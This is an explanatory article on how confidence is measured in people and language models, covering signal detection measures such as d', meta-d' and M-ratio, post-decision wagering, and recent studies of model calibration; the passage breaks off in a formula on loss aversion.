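# When Measures of Human Confidence Disagree, and What That Implies for Language Models

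## What does it mean for measures of confidence to disagree?

Psychologists use "confidence" to mean a person's sense of how likely their own answer is to be right. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from what people say, how they bet, how quickly they answer and what their brains do as they answer. They have begun to do much the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by computing a probability for each possible next piece of a word. The different measures often disagree.

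Suppose a language model is given a multiple-choice question about history. It picks option B, to which it assigns an internal probability of 0.62. When asked how sure it is, it replies that it is 95% sure. But when offered the chance to withdraw its answer and say "I don't know", it does so. Whether this model counts as confident depends on which of these three measures is used.

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow ran on themselves in the late nineteenth century. They felt a light pressure on a finger and then a slightly stronger or weaker one. They rated how clearly one seemed stronger, from 0 to 3, and also had to say which it was. Even when they reported noticing no difference, they chose correctly well over half the time, which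 suggests they knew more than their ratings indicated.

### Answers and judgments about answers

Peirce and Jastrow were doing two tasks at once. Saying which pressure was stronger is the original task, or type-1 task, and the experimenter can mark the answer right or wrong. Saying how sure one is of that answer is a type-2 judgment, because it is about one's own answer. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Someone with poor eyesight may do badly at reading distant signs and still know very well which of her readings to trust.

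*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a table with four cells: confident and right, confident and wrong, unsure and right, unsure and wrong. Every measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy uses counts like these, with finer levels of confidence where the data allow. A single answer, like the one in the invented case, is therefore little evidence of how well someone's confidence tracks their accuracy.

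### How researchers measure confidence in people

The most common way to measure confidence is to ask people for a rating after each answer. They may choose between "guess" and "sure", pick a point on a short scale, or give a percentage. Ratings are easy to collect and understand, but people differ in how readily they use the top of a scale.

In post-decision wagering, people bet on an answer they have already given instead of rating their confidence in it. They might bet £1 or £2, and they win real money if the answer is right. Psychologists proposed the method because they reasoned that people who want to win will reveal knowledge they might otherwise keep back. If people answer well above chance but bet no more on right answers than on wrong ones, they seem to be unaware of what they know.

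Opting out requires no language, so it can be used to study confidence in animals. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on half the trials they could decline to choose and take a smaller, certain reward. They took it most often when the motion was weak, which they could have done just by recognising hard stimuli. But they were also more accurate when they turned down the certain reward than when it wasn't offered, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the animals were using the state of their own decision on that trial. People can also opt out, by withholding an answer. *Conversational pragmatics* reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.82 between people's confidence in an answer and their decision to report it, so the two are closely related but don't always match.

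Researchers can record response time in almost any experiment without extra effort. Faster answers usually go with higher confidence, but the strength of the link depends on the task. *Left or right?* reports a much stronger link when people chose which of two openings they would walk through than when they judged which one looked wider.

In visibility reports, participants rate their experience instead of their answer. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Jimenez and colleagues describe as the common choice, has four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image, and an absolutely clear image.

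Finally, neural measures of confidence don't require a report. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, discuss recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in rats distinguishing odours. The cells fired differently after right and wrong choices, even when the choices were equally difficult and the rats had not yet learned the outcome.

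### What a language model offers instead

Some of these measures carry over easily to language models. Stated confidence, the figure a model gives when asked how confident it is, corresponds to a person's confidence rating. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer or withdraws an answer when the rules allow it, corresponds to opting out.

Answer probability has no good human equivalent. For a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probability the model gives to the letter of its chosen option, and sometimes rescale it to match accuracy. The model produces this number while answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out that stating confidence takes a further step, in which the model has to evaluate its own earlier output. So in the invented case, the answer probability of 0.62 belongs to the type-1 task, and the stated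 confidence of 95% is a type-2 judgment.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and see how often the answers agree in meaning. This is harder to do with people, who would remember their first reply. The last signal comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the model's internal activity. What a probe measures depends on what it is trained to predict. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would differ in meaning. A reading of high confidence from such a probe means that the model would probably repeat its answer, which may be wrong.

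Ghosh and colleagues compared these signals in five small models of the Qwen2.5 family and found many instances of the invented case. When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more on 13,121 of 15,000 questions. In a separate prompt, the researchers offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a confidence of at least 90. Under those rules, answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model with a 95% chance of being right should expect to gain 0.85 points by answering, while one with a 62% chance should expect to lose 0.14.

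### Level, separation and order

Measures can disagree in their overall level. In an example from Fleming and Lau, a person answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% of them right, rating her confidence at 90% for each right answer and 80% for each wrong one. Her ratings average 86%, far above her accuracy, so she is poorly calibrated. Good calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. We can extend the example with a second measure, the odds she accepts when betting, which imply 64% confidence in each right answer and 54% in each wrong one. The bets average 60%, the same as her accuracy, though they are still not perfectly calibrated, since every answer at 64% is right. The ratings and bets differ by 26 points on every answer, but both rank all her right answers above her wrong ones.

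Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to express how well a measure sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Her ratings and her bets both score 1, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change which answer in a pair has the higher confidence.

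Two measures can also agree in level but differ in separation, or how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its stated confidence is 60% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust, so the AUROC is 0.5. Agreement across samples is 80% for five of the same answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right. This is also perfectly calibrated. But of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher agreement in 12, equal agreement in 10 and lower agreement in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

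Something close to this happened in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. They also had the models choose among five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and rescaled the labels to match accuracy. On 842 questions with all the signals present, the rescaled labels were better calibrated, missing the true accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for agreement across samples. But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between answers given high and low confidence. The models got only 28% of these questions right, and the labels were well calibrated mostly because their rescaled values stayed near that figure. AUROC has a weakness too, since it tends to rise when the type-1 task gets easier. Psychologists developed another measure, meta-d', partly to deal with that.

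Even measures with the same level and the same separation can put individual answers in a different order. In this made-up example a model gets two of four answers right:

| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Agreement across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 40% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 80% |
| C | No | 60% | 20% |
| D | No | 20% | 60% |

Both signals average 50%, which equals the accuracy, and both have an AUROC of 0.75. But a user who keeps only the two most confident answers will keep A and C if they rank by stated confidence, and B and D if they rank by agreement.

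Changing the form of the question can change the order in which answers rank by confidence. In the Qwen2.5 models, the rank correlation between the 0 to 100 ratings and the five labels was only 0.126, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The correlation between the ratings and the choice to answer or pass was slightly negative. Part of the reason may be that nearly all the ratings were 90 or more, which left little difference between them to rank.

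Which confidence signal does better can also depend on the score used to compare them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares signals from the model gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science test. Agreement across samples had the highest correlation with correctness, 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence did better on a score that tracks how errors accumulate as the model answers questions in order from most to least confident. With only 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

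This limits what we can conclude from the opening case. If the model says 95% about nearly everything, the gap between 0.62 and 95% may be only a difference in level. If it usually says 99%, then its 95% expresses doubt. Fleming and Lau similarly criticize asking people to rate their memory out of ten only once, because one cannot tell from a single rating whether a person habitually gives high numbers or really fails to notice mistakes.

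### What a dissociation leaves open

Researchers speak of a dissociation when two measures meant to reflect the same confidence respond differently to a manipulation or predict different things. In *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation*, people who saw a score for how well a fellow witness had remembered an event volunteered more detailed answers than people who saw no score, but their confidence in those answers did not change significantly. A single underlying quantity could still explain both results, because average confidence was somewhat higher in the groups that saw a score, and a change in one quantity can push many answers over the threshold for speaking while barely changing a rating. For reasons like these, *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* calls a dissociation neither necessary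 nor sufficient for inferring that two separate things underlie the measures.

A double dissociation, in which one measure rises while the other falls, is stronger evidence. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that if two measures both rise with the same single cue, no change in that cue can move them in opposite directions. To apply this result, a researcher must know whether a higher value on each measure means more confidence or less. If slow answers might mean either doubt or care, the researcher cannot tell whether response time and ratings agree. Even a clean double dissociation shows only that the measures draw on more than one source, not which measure is wrong.

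Two measures of confidence may disagree because they measure different things. A measure may reflect the chance of being correct, readiness to act, conscious awareness, or what someone wants to tell others. In the invented case, 0.62 could be a fair estimate of the chance that B is right, and the withdrawal could be a sensible response to a heavy penalty for error. The 95% could reflect how a helpful assistant tends to talk.

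Only the chance of being correct can be checked against an answer key. Readiness to act also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer lost one point instead of two, giving the same answer with a 0.62 chance of being correct would be worthwhile. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured both in eight language models. Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right, by 0.16 of AUROC on average. If that holds generally, a user who reads "95%" as the chance that an answer is correct is misinterpreting it.

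Awareness is harder to measure, because researchers have no correct answer against which to check a person's report of experience. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this problem in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*. Their participants, 204 in the final analysis, judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line and said whether their confidence was high or low. On other trials, they redrew the line at the length they had seen, to record how long it had looked. One group saw lines with arrowheads that create a well-known illusion of length. Another group saw one kind of line three times as often as the other. A third group lost five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the opposite mistake.

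All three manipulations shifted people's confidence, but only the arrowheads changed the lengths they drew. The uneven mix of lines could reasonably affect confidence, since the more common answer is more likely to be right. The effect of the penalties is harder to explain, because they carry no information about which answer is correct and did not change how the lines looked. People's readiness to act seems to have influenced their ratings. This argument assumes that the redrawn lines faithfully record what people saw. The evidence that penalties and frequencies did not affect the drawings was also weak in the second experiment alone, though stronger when the researchers pooled both experiments.

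People's confidence ratings can also depend on what they want to tell others. In *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020) had 28 people judge the direction of moving dots with a series of simulated partners. The pair's joint answer was the one given with higher confidence. The partners were all equally accurate but differed in how much confidence they expressed, so people did best by matching their partner's usual level. They learned to do this, reporting more confidence with a more confident partner for the same strength of motion.

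## How is informed confidence told apart from high confidence?

In a study by Bang and colleagues, people paired with a confident partner reported more confidence themselves, though the dots were no easier to judge. Psychologists distinguish metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy, from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Simple measures do not separate the two. Fleming and Lau point out that if a modest person rates every answer "unsure", her ratings cannot track her accuracy, however well she knows which answers are right.

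Early studies of metacognition mostly correlated confidence with accuracy, according to Katyal and Fleming (2024), *The future of metacognition research*. Later researchers turned to signal detection theory, which separates what people know from their bias toward particular answers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In a detection task, a faint light might appear on half the trials, and after each trial an observer says whether there was one. Her hit rate is the share of light trials on which she says yes. Her false-alarm rate is the share of blank trials on which she says yes. The hit rate alone doesn't show how well she sees, because saying yes every time would make it perfect.

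Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives an observer some amount of evidence that a light appeared, treated as a single number. Noise in the eye and brain makes this number vary even when the stimulus stays the same. Over many blank trials the values form a bell curve, and over many light trials they form a second one, equally wide but centred on a higher value. Because the curves overlap, some blank trials produce more evidence than some light trials, so she cannot avoid every error. She says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called her criterion.

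Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Researchers cannot see the curves, but they can work out the distance from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. About 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. An observer with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 therefore has a d' of about 2. A second formula gives the position of the criterion:

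c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c is 0, which puts the criterion halfway between the curves, so she favours neither answer. If she becomes more cautious and raises her criterion by one standard deviation, her hit rate falls to 0.50 and her false-alarm rate to about 0.02. She now gets 74% of trials right, down from 84%. But z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2, so d' is still 2, which means she sees as well as she did before.

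### Applying the method to confidence

The same terms apply to type-2 judgments. A type-2 hit is high confidence in a right answer, and a type-2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. Several researchers put the type-2 hit and false alarm rates into the formula for d' and called the result "type-2 d'".

The formula for type-2 d' assumes two bell curves of equal width. Even if the evidence for a light has that form, the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't. Right "yes" answers come from the part of the light curve above the criterion, and wrong "yes" answers come from the upper tail of the blank curve. Both parts are lopsided and their widths differ, so type-2 d' can change just because a person gives high ratings more freely.

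The type-2 ROC curve avoids this assumption. If people rate confidence from 1 to 4, the researcher first counts only 4 as high, then 3 and 4, then everything above 1. Each cut-off gives a type-2 hit rate and a type-2 false-alarm rate, which the researcher plots against each other. *HMeta-d*, which describes a way of fitting such data, notes that the curve bows upwards when a person's ratings for right and wrong answers overlap little. The area under the curve is the AUROC described earlier.

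In theory, the AUROC doesn't depend on how freely someone gives high ratings. But it rises on easier tasks, because people make fewer pure guesses on them, and nobody can tell which of their pure guesses will turn out right. Suppose an unbiased observer bases her confidence on all the evidence behind her choice. Under the bell-curve model, her AUROC will be about 0.66 when d' is 1, 0.80 when d' is 2 and 0.90 when d' is 3. So a person who scores 0.66 on a hard task may be using her evidence just as well as one who scores 0.80 on an easier task.

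Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. In the model, d' and the criterion determine the type-2 ROC curve of an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the choice. Each value of d' has its own curve, and the curves don't cross, so a researcher can find the one that passes through a person's type-2 hits and false alarms and read off its d'. This value is meta-d', the type-1 sensitivity at which an ideal observer would produce the observed confidence data.

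Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the M-ratio. Fleming and Lau treat a value of 1 as ideal and interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the choice is lost when people judge their confidence.

### Three observers with the same eyesight

Three hypothetical unbiased observers each have a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, so they are equally accurate, with a d' of about 2. They differ only in when they say they are highly confident.

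| Observer | Highly confident when right | Highly confident when wrong | Type-2 d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 14% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 59% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 92% | 67% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

C looks the worst, with high confidence in two thirds of the wrong answers, yet C's meta-d' is as high as A's. We can see why by centring the blank curve at −1 and the light curve at +1, with the criterion at 0. An ideal observer is highly confident when the evidence lies more than a distance k from the criterion, in either direction. We need only follow the light trials, because the blank trials mirror them.

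On a light trial, the observer is right when the evidence is above 0, which has a probability of 0.841, and wrong otherwise, with a probability of 0.159. Setting k = 1 gives A's figures. The evidence is above 1 on half the light trials, so the observer has high confidence in 0.500/0.841, or 59%, of right answers. The evidence is below −1, two standard deviations under the centre, on 0.023 of light trials, so the observer has high confidence in 0.023/0.159, or 14%, of wrong answers.

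With k = 0.25, the evidence is above 0.25 on 0.773 of light trials and below −0.25 on 0.106 of them. Dividing as before gives 92% and 67%, which are C's figures. A and C use the same evidence equally well, and C just has a much laxer criterion for saying "highly confident".

No value of k will produce B's figures from these curves. As A shows, someone with a d' of 2 who was highly confident in 59% of right answers would be highly confident in only 14% of wrong ones. To fit B, the curves have to move closer together, to centres of −0.4 and +0.4, with k at about 0.69. An observer with those curves would be right with a probability of 0.655 and both right and highly confident with a probability of 0.386, so they would be highly confident in 59% of right answers. They would be wrong with a probability of 0.345 and both wrong and highly confident with a probability of 0.138, so they would be highly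 confident in 40% of wrong answers. The new centres are 0.8 apart, so B's meta-d' is 0.8 and the M-ratio is 0.4. B gets 84% of trials right but rates confidence like someone who would get about 66% right. Blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can make good guesses about things they report not seeing, is a more extreme case of the same pattern.

The difference matters to anyone who has to decide which answers to check. When C is unsure, the answer is right only 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. When B is unsure, the answer is right 78% of the time, so B's doubts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. C could also match A by reporting high confidence only when the evidence was stronger, but no change of cut-off would make B match A.

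The table also shows that type-2 d' wrongly scores A well above C. The AUROC has the same problem when the only ratings are "high" and "not high", giving 0.73 for A and 0.63 for C. With finely graded ratings, both would score 0.80. Researchers who collect only coarse ratings can therefore mistake a lax criterion for poor insight, even when their measure is free of bias in theory.

Meta-d' cannot show why B's confidence is so poorly informed. Extra noise in the evidence used for the rating would lower meta-d', but so would a standard for "highly confident" that varies from trial to trial. Katyal and Fleming note more generally that meta-d' doesn't model how people arrive at a confidence rating.

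### How the measures perform on real data

Most of these properties follow from the mathematics of bell curves, and real people may not fit the model. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six existing datasets in which people made two-choice judgments about what they saw and rated their confidence.

Rahnev first tested whether the measures respond to a known loss of information. In a small random share of trials, Rahnev lowered the confidence rating by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if the answer was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when 2% of trials were altered, and to 0.72 when 6% were. Rahnev concludes that all the measures are valid. But the test is fairly easy, because a measure could pass it and still respond to many things besides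 metacognitive sensitivity.

The next tests checked for such side effects. Measures without any correction depended heavily on how easy the task was. Averaged over the datasets, the AUROC was 2.3 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest, and meta-d' was 2.5 higher. For M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d', the difference was only −0.18, a slight overcorrection. Subtracting d' from meta-d', which some researchers had preferred, overcorrected more, with a difference of −0.58.

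Rahnev also recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident overall. With higher confidence, the AUROC rose by about half a standard deviation and M-ratio by about a quarter, even though the AUROC is reputed to be free of bias. A preference for one of the two answers seemed to have little effect, but only ten people took part in the relevant experiment.

Rahnev tested reliability by computing each measure separately from people's odd and even trials. The two scores correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials, but only at 0.42 with 50. Scores from different days agreed much less. In data from 70 people who did the same task on six days, the reliability of M-ratio from one day to another was 0.42 even with 400 trials a day, where 1 would be perfect. People's average confidence was far more stable, with a reliability above 0.86. Metacognitive bias thus looks like a lasting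 trait, while a person's M-ratio on one day only weakly predicts their M-ratio on another. M-ratio may still be reliable enough for comparing two conditions within one session.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments with 6,912 participants. M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each additional unit of d', a small but detectable effect. When Guggenmos split each person's trials into two interleaved halves, the two halves' M-ratios correlated at 0.6 or less in studies with under 400 trials. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but both halves came from the same data. Rahnev suspects that these correlations were lower than his own because many of the studies in the database mix different conditions.

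Guggenmos also found that reliability depended on how researchers collected the ratings. It averaged 0.83 when people gave their answer and their confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards. In simulations, reliability also depended heavily on task difficulty, and the correlation was only 0.2 with 250 trials and 60% correct answers. M-ratio has d' in the denominator, so a small error in d' can produce an absurd result when d' is close to zero. Even among people who performed clearly above chance over at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio.

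Mixing easy and hard trials in a task inflates M-ratio, because people can look well informed just by noticing which trials are hard. Many experiments create this mixture by adjusting the difficulty as they go to keep everyone at the same accuracy.

Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default, because none of the other 16 measures was clearly better overall. The closest alternative, which estimates how much noise enters the confidence rating, did about as well and has the advantage of an explicit model, but it takes more computing. Because the two measures respond to overall confidence in opposite directions, Rahnev suggests using both when bias might explain a result. He also warns that an M-ratio below 1 doesn't prove that information was lost on the way to the rating, although Fleming and Lau had interpreted it that way.

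### Language models on two-choice tasks

Researchers disagree about whether language models have metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that find signs of it and others that conclude models are far from giving effective confidence judgments. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures, since few studies correct for how well the model does the task.

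*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) comes closest to the human method. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to say whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, far more than a human participant would complete.

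The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had informative confidence in every task, but none was ideal. Difficulty distorted the AUROC much as it does in people. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks while its M-ratio did not, which suggests that the tasks differed in difficulty and GPT-5 used its evidence about equally well in all of them. The two measures disagreed in one comparison, where Mistral judging speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging sentiment.

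These M-ratios may be somewhat too high because natural sentences vary a lot in difficulty. This variation raises the M-ratio of a model that rates obvious cases as obvious, just as it does for a person.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models would move their type-1 criterion. Without asking for confidence, they told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks. Its criterion, c, was below −0.6 when the warning concerned one answer and above 0.6 when it concerned the other. For the observer with a d' of 2, moving c from 0 to 0.6 would cut hits from 84% to 66% and false alarms from 16% to 5%. The other two models mostly shifted in the right direction too, but less consistently. The wording of a prompt can therefore considerably change how readily a model gives an answer, even when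 its evidence stays the same.

A much smaller study shows how little a high AUROC can mean on its own. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, had gpt-4.1-nano decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. On 108 scored trials it was right 93.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.876. An ideal observer with that accuracy and no bias would reach about 0.90. However, the model's AUROC rests on only seven wrong answers, five of them from the nine trials in which moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs. On those nine, the model was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. Nazzal sensibly treats the meta-d' results as exploratory.

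### When a "yes" hardly distinguishes right from wrong

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used type-2 d' in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether the model knew the answer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement between saying "yes" or "no" and getting the question right or wrong, at 90.7%. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so its agreement would have been higher if it had said "yes" every time. The same is true of the other two commercial models in the study, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

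On type-2 d', however, Gemini scored lowest of the three, at 0.68, against 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude. The published figures imply that Gemini said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude the shares were about 84% and 53%.

Type-2 d' doesn't fully control for bias, as observers A and C show, although Park and colleagues describe it as doing so. If A lowered the standard for high confidence until 97% of right answers met it, A's type-2 d' would fall from 1.3 to about 0.8, even though A's evidence would be just as good. Some of Gemini's low score may likewise reflect how readily it answers yes.

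The researchers also tried to improve the self-knowledge of small open models through training. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on whether its answers were right and whether its "yes" or "no" matched their correctness, and moved the original towards the copies that did best. Type-2 d' for Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than for any of the commercial models. The share of questions to which it said yes also rose, from 18% to 51%, so a change of criterion could again have contributed. The AUROC computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" also improved in all three sizes of Qwen model that they tested this way, which is better evidence that the models' confidence had become more informed.

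### The scale offered to the model

A model's stated confidence also depends on the numbers it can choose from. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six main models on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, each model gave one of its three most common ratings at least 78% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

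M-ratios varied with the scale the models used to rate their confidence. Dai and Wang report higher M-ratios for all the models on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than either. When they allowed only numbers from 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top of the range, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave numbers well outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

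The raw counts clearly show the clustering on round numbers, but the M-ratios are harder to interpret. Dai and Wang give the formula for type-2 d' as their formula for meta-d', and their d' also comes from the model's confidence in right and wrong answers, divided at a different point. Their ratio therefore compares two measures of the model's confidence, so a value of 0.92 doesn't mean that the rating reflects 92% of the evidence behind the answer.

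The advantage of the 0 to 20 scale may also be partly an artefact of the cut-off used to define high confidence. Dai and Wang converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and counted those above a cut-off, such as 0.9, as high. With that cut-off, 19 and 20 count as high on the 0 to 20 scale, but only 10 does on the 0 to 10 scale. Type-2 d' depends on where the cut-off falls, so it could differ between scales even if the models' confidence were equally informed on all of them. Comparing AUROCs across the scales would be a better test, though scales with very few steps would still be at a disadvantage.

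### Questions with many possible answers

Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. When a model has to name the city a singer comes from, there are no "light" and "blank" trials, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate to calculate d' from. A question with four options also fits poorly, because one criterion on a single line of evidence cannot represent a choice among four. Rahnev notes that most of the 17 measures work only for two-choice tasks.

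One workaround is to treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and high and low confidence as the two responses. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this fails because d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio has to be close to 1 for any model. An earlier version of the paper used this method, and the small differences it found between models turned out to reflect the widths of their evidence distributions.

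The standard calculation assumes that the bell curves for right and wrong answers are equally wide, which isn't always true. Cacioli measured confidence in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), using the answer probability averaged over the pieces of each answer. The spread for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 times the spread for right answers in Mistral to 1.18 times in the base version of Llama 3.

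Cacioli's replacement comes from information theory and doesn't require two choices or bell curves. Before seeing a model's confidence, we are uncertain whether its answer is right, and most uncertain if the model is right half the time. The measure is the fraction of this uncertainty removed by learning the confidence, from 0 if confidence is useless to 1 if it shows for certain whether the answer is right. The measure still depends partly on the criterion. With ratings of only "high" and "not high", it is about 0.13 for observer A, 0.07 for C and 0.02 for B, so A and C still get different scores. Cacioli reduced this problem by sorting confidence into eight levels.

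The four models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, for a total of 224,000 trials. At the standard setting, the fraction on one of the two sets of questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2, the most accurate model, to 0.30 for base Llama 3, the least accurate. If a user kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, Llama's accuracy would rise from 48% to 74%, and Gemma's from 63% to 80%. Gemma would still be more accurate, but Llama's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, so the newer measure made no practical difference here.

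All of this depends on marking the answers correctly. Earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic marking often rejected right answers when the model had put them inside a longer sentence. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The inverse relation between accuracy and informativeness weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. When people checked a sample of the answers that the corrected marking still rejected, 18% were right.

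## Does betting reveal confidence better than asking?

Corrections such as meta-d' adjust for people using a rating scale too freely or too sparingly, but they can't recover knowledge that people leave out of their ratings. In 2007 the psychologists Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey argued that post-decision wagering would reveal this knowledge. People in their experiments gave an answer and then bet a small or a large amount on it, winning the stake if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. The psychologists reasoned that someone who knows she is right should bet high, so if she often bets low after right answers, she doesn't know that she is right. They called the method an objective measure of awareness.

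Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, adds that bets avoid a problem with questions. People may understand words like "aware" or "confident" differently, and their answers can depend on how someone asks. Persaud cites a patient with amnesia whom Édouard Claparède described in 1911. After Claparède pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand, she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him, but said she didn't remember the pinprick. She told him that one never knows who might be holding a pin, but only after he kept asking why she pulled away.

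### The three experiments

Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* reports that the first experiment involved GY, a man with blindsight after a car accident. He had to say whether a faint striped pattern was present in the blind part of his visual field. He insisted that he was guessing, yet he was right 70% of the time. He bet high after only 48% of his right answers. He did bet high when he consciously saw the pattern.

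In the second experiment, people memorised strings of letters and then learned that the strings had followed a rule, but not what the rule was. They judged whether new strings followed the same rule and bet £1 or £2 on each judgment. They were right 81% of the time, but bet £2 on only 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones. At those rates, they would have won an average of about 92p a string, compared with £1.24 if they had bet £2 every time. Their bets still contained some information about accuracy, since answers with a £2 bet were right about 86% of the time and answers with a £1 bet about 78%.

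The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it. People came to prefer the good decks, but usually turned over at least 30 more cards from them before betting heavily. In another version, the experimenters asked people every ten cards what they knew about the game, and the delay disappeared. Persaud takes this as a sign that questions can change the awareness they are supposed to measure. The questions may also have made people more willing to act on what they already knew.

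### Why a low bet may not mean doubt

All three experiments depend on the assumption that people bet low because they lack awareness. But most people are loss averse, which means that losing a sum of money bothers them more than winning the same sum pleases them. In 2008 Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher argued that loss aversion could explain the low bets.

Suppose a person thinks her answer has a chance p of being right, and losing one unit feels L times as bad as winning one feels good. A bet of s units is then worth this much to her:

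s × [p − L × (1 − p)]

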